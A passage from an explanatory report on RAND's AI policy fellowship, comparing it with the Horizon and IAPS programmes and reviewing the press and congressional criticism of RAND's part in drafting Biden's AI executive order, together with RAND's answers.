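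Of the five fellows with a later post on record, three have it at RAND, if Paskov's change of title was a real change of job. The fellowship may also help people meet the experience requirements for other RAND jobs. Like the residency, the research scientist job required three years of relevant work from people with a master's degree, and it required five from those with only a bachelor's. If RAND counted the fellowship as professional experience, the maximum three years would be just enough for a fellow with a master's but two years short for one with only a bachelor's.

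None of this shows how much the fellowship itself helped people's careers. Lin had three policy research jobs before RAND and might have reached the White House without the fellowship. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants whom RAND nearly accepted, and only RAND could run it.

### The Horizon and IAPS fellowships

Two other programmes recruit from much the same group. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funds, places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on emerging technology. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, runs a short programme for people who want to enter the field, and its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* sets out the terms in detail.

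| | RAND | Horizon | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually six months, renewable up to three years | One to two years | Three months, with extensions possible |
| Hours | Full-time or part-time | Full-time | Full-time, with a few part-time places |
| Location | RAND's US or UK offices, or remote | The host's office | Two weeks in Washington, then Washington, London or remote |
| Main work | The fellow's own research, with a mentor | The host's work | A project with a mentor, usually part of the mentor's existing work |
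| Aim | To develop policy analysts and "implementors" | To bring technology expertise into policy jobs | To start or redirect a career in AI policy |

IAPS pays fellows $18,000 for the three months and senior fellows $24,000, and adds $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. Without the supplement, the annual rate is $72,000 to $96,000, well within RAND's range of $40,000 to $200,000.

Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, a placement programme much like Horizon's, cost $2.87 million for 15 fellows in 2022, or about $191,000 each. That included grants to some of the hosts and the expense of running the programme, so the fellows received less. Open Philanthropy published every fellow's name and host. Only a third of the class worked in government during the fellowship, with three fellows at federal agencies and two in Senate offices. The other ten went to think tanks and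 other nonprofits, none of them to RAND.

Someone who wants a government job would probably do better with a placement program than with RAND, because the placement program puts some fellows in a government office from the start. A RAND fellow has to make that move afterwards, as Lin did. RAND's advantage is time for independent research. IAPS accepts only a limited number of independent projects in each class, and a congressional office will have its own priorities.

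IAPS is the easiest of the three to treat as a first step because it requires no policy experience, expects to take up to 45 people in spring 2027, and gives each of them weekly career coaching. It lists RAND among the employers its alumni have joined, but doesn't say whether they became fellows or staff. Chung went from IAPS into RAND's fellowship, and Baker has mentored IAPS fellows while at RAND.

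RAND's programme is an entry point for some fellows and a mid-career step for others. Sett came from university and internships, while Wei and Paskov seem to have used the fellowship to move from technical careers into AI policy. Chung and Chessen already had years of experience in national security, and Lin, despite having the shortest career, had held several research jobs. The programmes don't divide neatly by seniority, though. Yvette Bourcicot, a recent IAPS fellow, had been a principal deputy assistant secretary of the Army, so even IAPS's three-month course attracts people who have held high office and want to change subject.

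## What reporters and members of Congress alleged, and how RAND answered

The public dispute over RAND's AI work began in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen Horizon fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Over the next two and a half years, critics turned to RAND's leaders and the money RAND took from Open Philanthropy, but they have said much less about RAND's own fellows.

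### Politico's reports of 2023

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the October report. The three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for such fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on long-term dangers instead of rules that would restrict tech companies now.

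Lazzaro called the influence covert, though by mid-2024 Horizon had a public page introducing its fellows. The main charge, that a donor was paying people inside Congress, doesn't apply to RAND's fellows, who stay at RAND. But the two programmes are linked, since Horizon has placed people at RAND and Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

In mid-December 2023, Politico reported that Jeff Alstott, TASP's director, and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The technology news site VentureBeat repeated Politico's description of Matheny and Alstott as "well-known effective altruists".

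Politico also reported that some RAND staff had voiced concern at an internal meeting, which someone had recorded. Neither VentureBeat's account of the article nor DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) mentions this, so Politico is the only source for the meeting.

RAND did not deny helping. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers. Sella Nevo, who then ran RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that the article's tone was "conspiratorial" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He said he wasn't surprised that so many people in AI security had links to effective altruism, because until recently effective altruists had been among the few people working on the subject.

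Nevo also said that his centre had no direct part in the order and hadn't known about it. He added that the order's rules on model weights followed voluntary commitments that the White House had announced months before his team's report on protecting weights. That is a reasonable defence of the Meselson Center, but Politico's claim was mainly about Alstott, who ran a different centre and was one of Nevo's co-authors on the weights report.

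RAND and its critics therefore disagreed less about what RAND had done than about whether it was proper. One AI researcher told Politico that it is acceptable for a think tank to help an administration write up its own priorities, but that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions. The researcher called this an "influence operation", as quoted in the conservative outlet Liberty Nation. RAND's spokesperson had defended it in almost the same terms, saying that RAND had only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

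It would help to know who paid for the drafting time. If a government office commissioned the work, RAND was doing its usual business, but if gifts paid for it, a private donor was subsidizing the drafting of federal policy, perhaps unknowingly. Most of the 2023 money can't have paid for much of the work, because Open Philanthropy awarded $10.5 million of it in October, the month Biden signed the order.

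### What the order required

The order's reporting rules are in section 4.2 of the text in the Federal Register (2023). They relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report three kinds of information:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from attack;
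- who held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harmful things, such as help with biological weapons or find software flaws.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total capacity.

Until Commerce set its own definitions, the rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Six weeks before the order, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a Senate subcommittee that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than any earlier system had used. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

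These were disclosure rules. Companies had to describe their security, but section 4.2 set no minimum standard for it. They also had to hand over test results, but bad results didn't give the government power to block the model.

President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Some accounts attribute the revocation to Trump's own AI order, but he issued that order three days later, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* explains.

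### The House Science Committee's letter

On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wrote just before Politico published its article about RAND and the order, so the letter wasn't a response to it.

NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would pay outside groups for research. The members wanted it to award the money openly and hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists. They wrote in their letter that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and hadn't benefited from expert criticism, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. The letter began by applauding NIST's work, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency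 in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported.

The letter criticizes organizations that make claims about AI without evidence, produce results that others can't reproduce, or cite research that hasn't been through robust review, such as academic peer review. Its main text doesn't name RAND, but a footnote gives RAND's study of chatbots and biological attacks as an example.

The footnote was a fair warning about relying on early results. In December 2023 only the interim report was out, and it said chatbots could help someone plan an attack. The final report, published the next year, found no measurable change in risk. RAND does review its own publications, so the complaint is strongest if "robust review" means review by people RAND didn't choose.

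Politico connected the letter to RAND as a possible recipient of NIST's money by reporting that RAND and NIST planned a partnership. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) took up the story, though NIST had not said who would get the work. DailyAI also suggested that Open Philanthropy's grants explained the biological study's warnings. The study's final result makes that less likely, because a donor worried about AI catastrophe would hardly have paid for a finding that chatbots made no difference. The study also apparently came from outside TASP, so the allegation doesn't apply to the fellowship.

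### Senator Cruz's letter

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, began investigating people who worked in government while outside organizations paid them. He asked the Commerce Department and three other agencies for records of anyone they had taken on to carry out the AI order. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) gives one reason for his concern: agencies did not have to report such assignments to the government's central personnel office.

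On September 13, 2024, Cruz wrote Matheny a letter, which is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). In much of it, he accuses RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media, citing RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation and a paper on generative AI that Bilva Chandra co-wrote. The rest concerns the AI order and RAND's ties to companies that, in his view, stood to gain from it.

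Some of those ties were real but out of date or badly described. Cruz wrote that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on December 31, 2023, more than eight months before the letter. More importantly, though, Matheny held the seat while RAND staff were working on the order. Cruz also named Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023.

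The letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, though there were personal and financial connections. Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main funders, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The order may not have benefited Anthropic. Cruz argued that it protected established companies, but its reporting rules initially applied to companies training the very largest models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A small competitor that trained its models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations had nothing to report. If computing had become cheaper and the threshold had not changed, the rules could have reached smaller companies, which find paperwork harder to afford, and Cruz's argument would have been stronger. The order directed Commerce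 to update the threshold regularly, which could have prevented this.

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role. He asked for the names of all "employees, fellows, researchers, contractors, and consultants" who had worked on the order or advised the government about it before publication. He also asked whom RAND had hired from the federal government since the order, and who at RAND had been paid by another organization. He requested a list of meetings as well, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). No reply from RAND appears to be public.

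### Did the order adopt all six of Alstott's recommendations?

Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott made to the Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Required reports; planned identity checks for foreign customers only; set no security standard for clusters |
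| Make developers of models above about 10²⁶ operations keep them secure against theft and leaks | Used the same threshold, but required developers only to report their security measures |
| Have independent assessors review these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their test results; included no power to hold a model back |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Required reports to the government, without a safe harbour in those rules |
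| Make gene synthesis companies check who their customers are | Called for a framework to encourage customer checks, and tied federal research funding to it |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Used the same framework and funding condition, not a general requirement |

The order covered most of Alstott's subjects but adopted none of the six recommendations in full. It differed most from the third, which proposed a review that Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review before a rocket launch, in which the government can refuse permission. The order instead called for companies to send in their results.

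The order's threshold for clusters was also looser than the 10,000 advanced chips Alstott suggested. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, could do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training, so reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 of them, or perhaps half that at lower precision.

The overlap still supports Politico's account. Both texts include the 10²⁶ figure and the idea of reporting clusters. But the testimony didn't necessarily come before the order was drafted. Biden signed the order only 41 days after the testimony, and if Alstott was already sending drafts to the White House, both texts may have drawn on the same proposals. Cruz was probably right that RAND influenced section 4, but wrong that the order contained everything Alstott had asked for.

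### Fox News and the Washington Examiner

By September 2025 Trump had revoked the order, and critics were focusing instead on Matheny's influence over who works in government. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda* quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official, who accused Matheny of placing people with a "doomerism" view of AI in jobs in government and at its contractors.

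The article's better evidence is a speech that Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017. He said that effective altruists should take more government jobs, that even "fairly junior positions" could have great influence, and that contractors and think tanks offered another way in. Six years later, he used a gift from Open Philanthropy to launch a programme at RAND that was open to undergraduates. The programme clearly resembles what he had recommended. This shows that Matheny thought such careers were valuable, but it doesn't show that RAND chose fellows for their beliefs.

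RAND gave its clearest public answer about the order to Fox. A spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it and that RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise "in response to requests from policymakers". Cruz had written that Matheny openly admitted RAND's help days before the signing. Both can be true, since Matheny could acknowledge the work without doing any of it. It is unclear from the statement whether policymakers asked for help wording rules they had already chosen or for ideas about what the rules should be.

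The spokesperson said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND looked at AI, and that Matheny wanted talented young people to enter public service. RAND also pointed to its research on subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres and energy for AI.

Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), published in April, used government records to show that Matheny, while working at the White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan under the same 1970 law. Buchanan came from the Georgetown centre that Matheny used to run, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. Buchanan then helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep.

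Buchanan's salary was funded differently from the Horizon fellows' salaries. Georgetown paid him, and the federal government reimbursed Georgetown each month. Buchanan told the paper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. This happened before Matheny joined RAND, so it is evidence about how he hires, not about RAND's fellowship.

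### How much a donor can influence without giving orders

No critic has produced an example of Open Philanthropy telling RAND what to conclude, but critics can make a serious case without one. A donor can decide which subjects get researchers and which people get a start in the field. Officials could then hear far more about some problems than others, even if every study were honest. Critics of effective altruism say that bias, misinformation and copyright have been neglected in this way.

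Some evidence at RAND supports this. Open Philanthropy categorized its first gift under risks from advanced AI, and the fellowship was advertised on a jobs board for effective altruists. None of CAST's eight listed research areas is specifically about discrimination or copyright. But a science students' newsletter also carried the advert, and RAND as a whole covers much more than CAST does, including the use of chatbots for mental health support.

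RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. It discloses who paid for its published research and has a conflict-of-interest policy. The biological study suggests that its researchers can publish a result some donors might not welcome. These are good answers to the charge that donors buy conclusions, but they don't address whether donors influence which subjects RAND studies.

RAND's government clients choose its research subjects more directly than its donors do, because they commission particular studies. But government agencies, unlike private foundations, answer to Congress. A foundation can also pick a president who already shares its priorities, and then it has little need to give instructions.

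That makes cause and effect hard to separate. The Examiner noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. In Fortune (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement against AI risk, called it "a top down one" rather than a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, who defends it, replied that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. He is right about the risk, but his reply doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's complaint about who gets heard.

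Funding could also discourage dissent. A fellow on a six-month contract who hopes for a renewal has a reason not to attack the views of the programme's main donor or of RAND's president. This is plausible, but there is no documented case of it at RAND. Some staff did speak up at the recorded meeting, though the recording can't show how many others kept quiet.

### Whether a fellow helped to draft the order

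No available source shows that anyone in RAND's fellowship worked on Executive Order 14110. Politico's account mentions Alstott and other RAND personnel, but the articles and letters that drew on it don't identify any of the others as fellows. Cruz asked for fellows' names, but his request doesn't show that he had found a fellow who worked on the order. The request would also have covered Horizon fellows placed at RAND.

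Fellows had little time to work on the order, because RAND first called for applications at most a few months before Biden signed it on October 30, 2023. Kevin Wei is the only confirmed fellow known to have started that year, and nothing connects Wei with the order. A fellow who started that autumn could have helped Alstott during the weekly day of client work, and that fellow's name might never have appeared in any public record.
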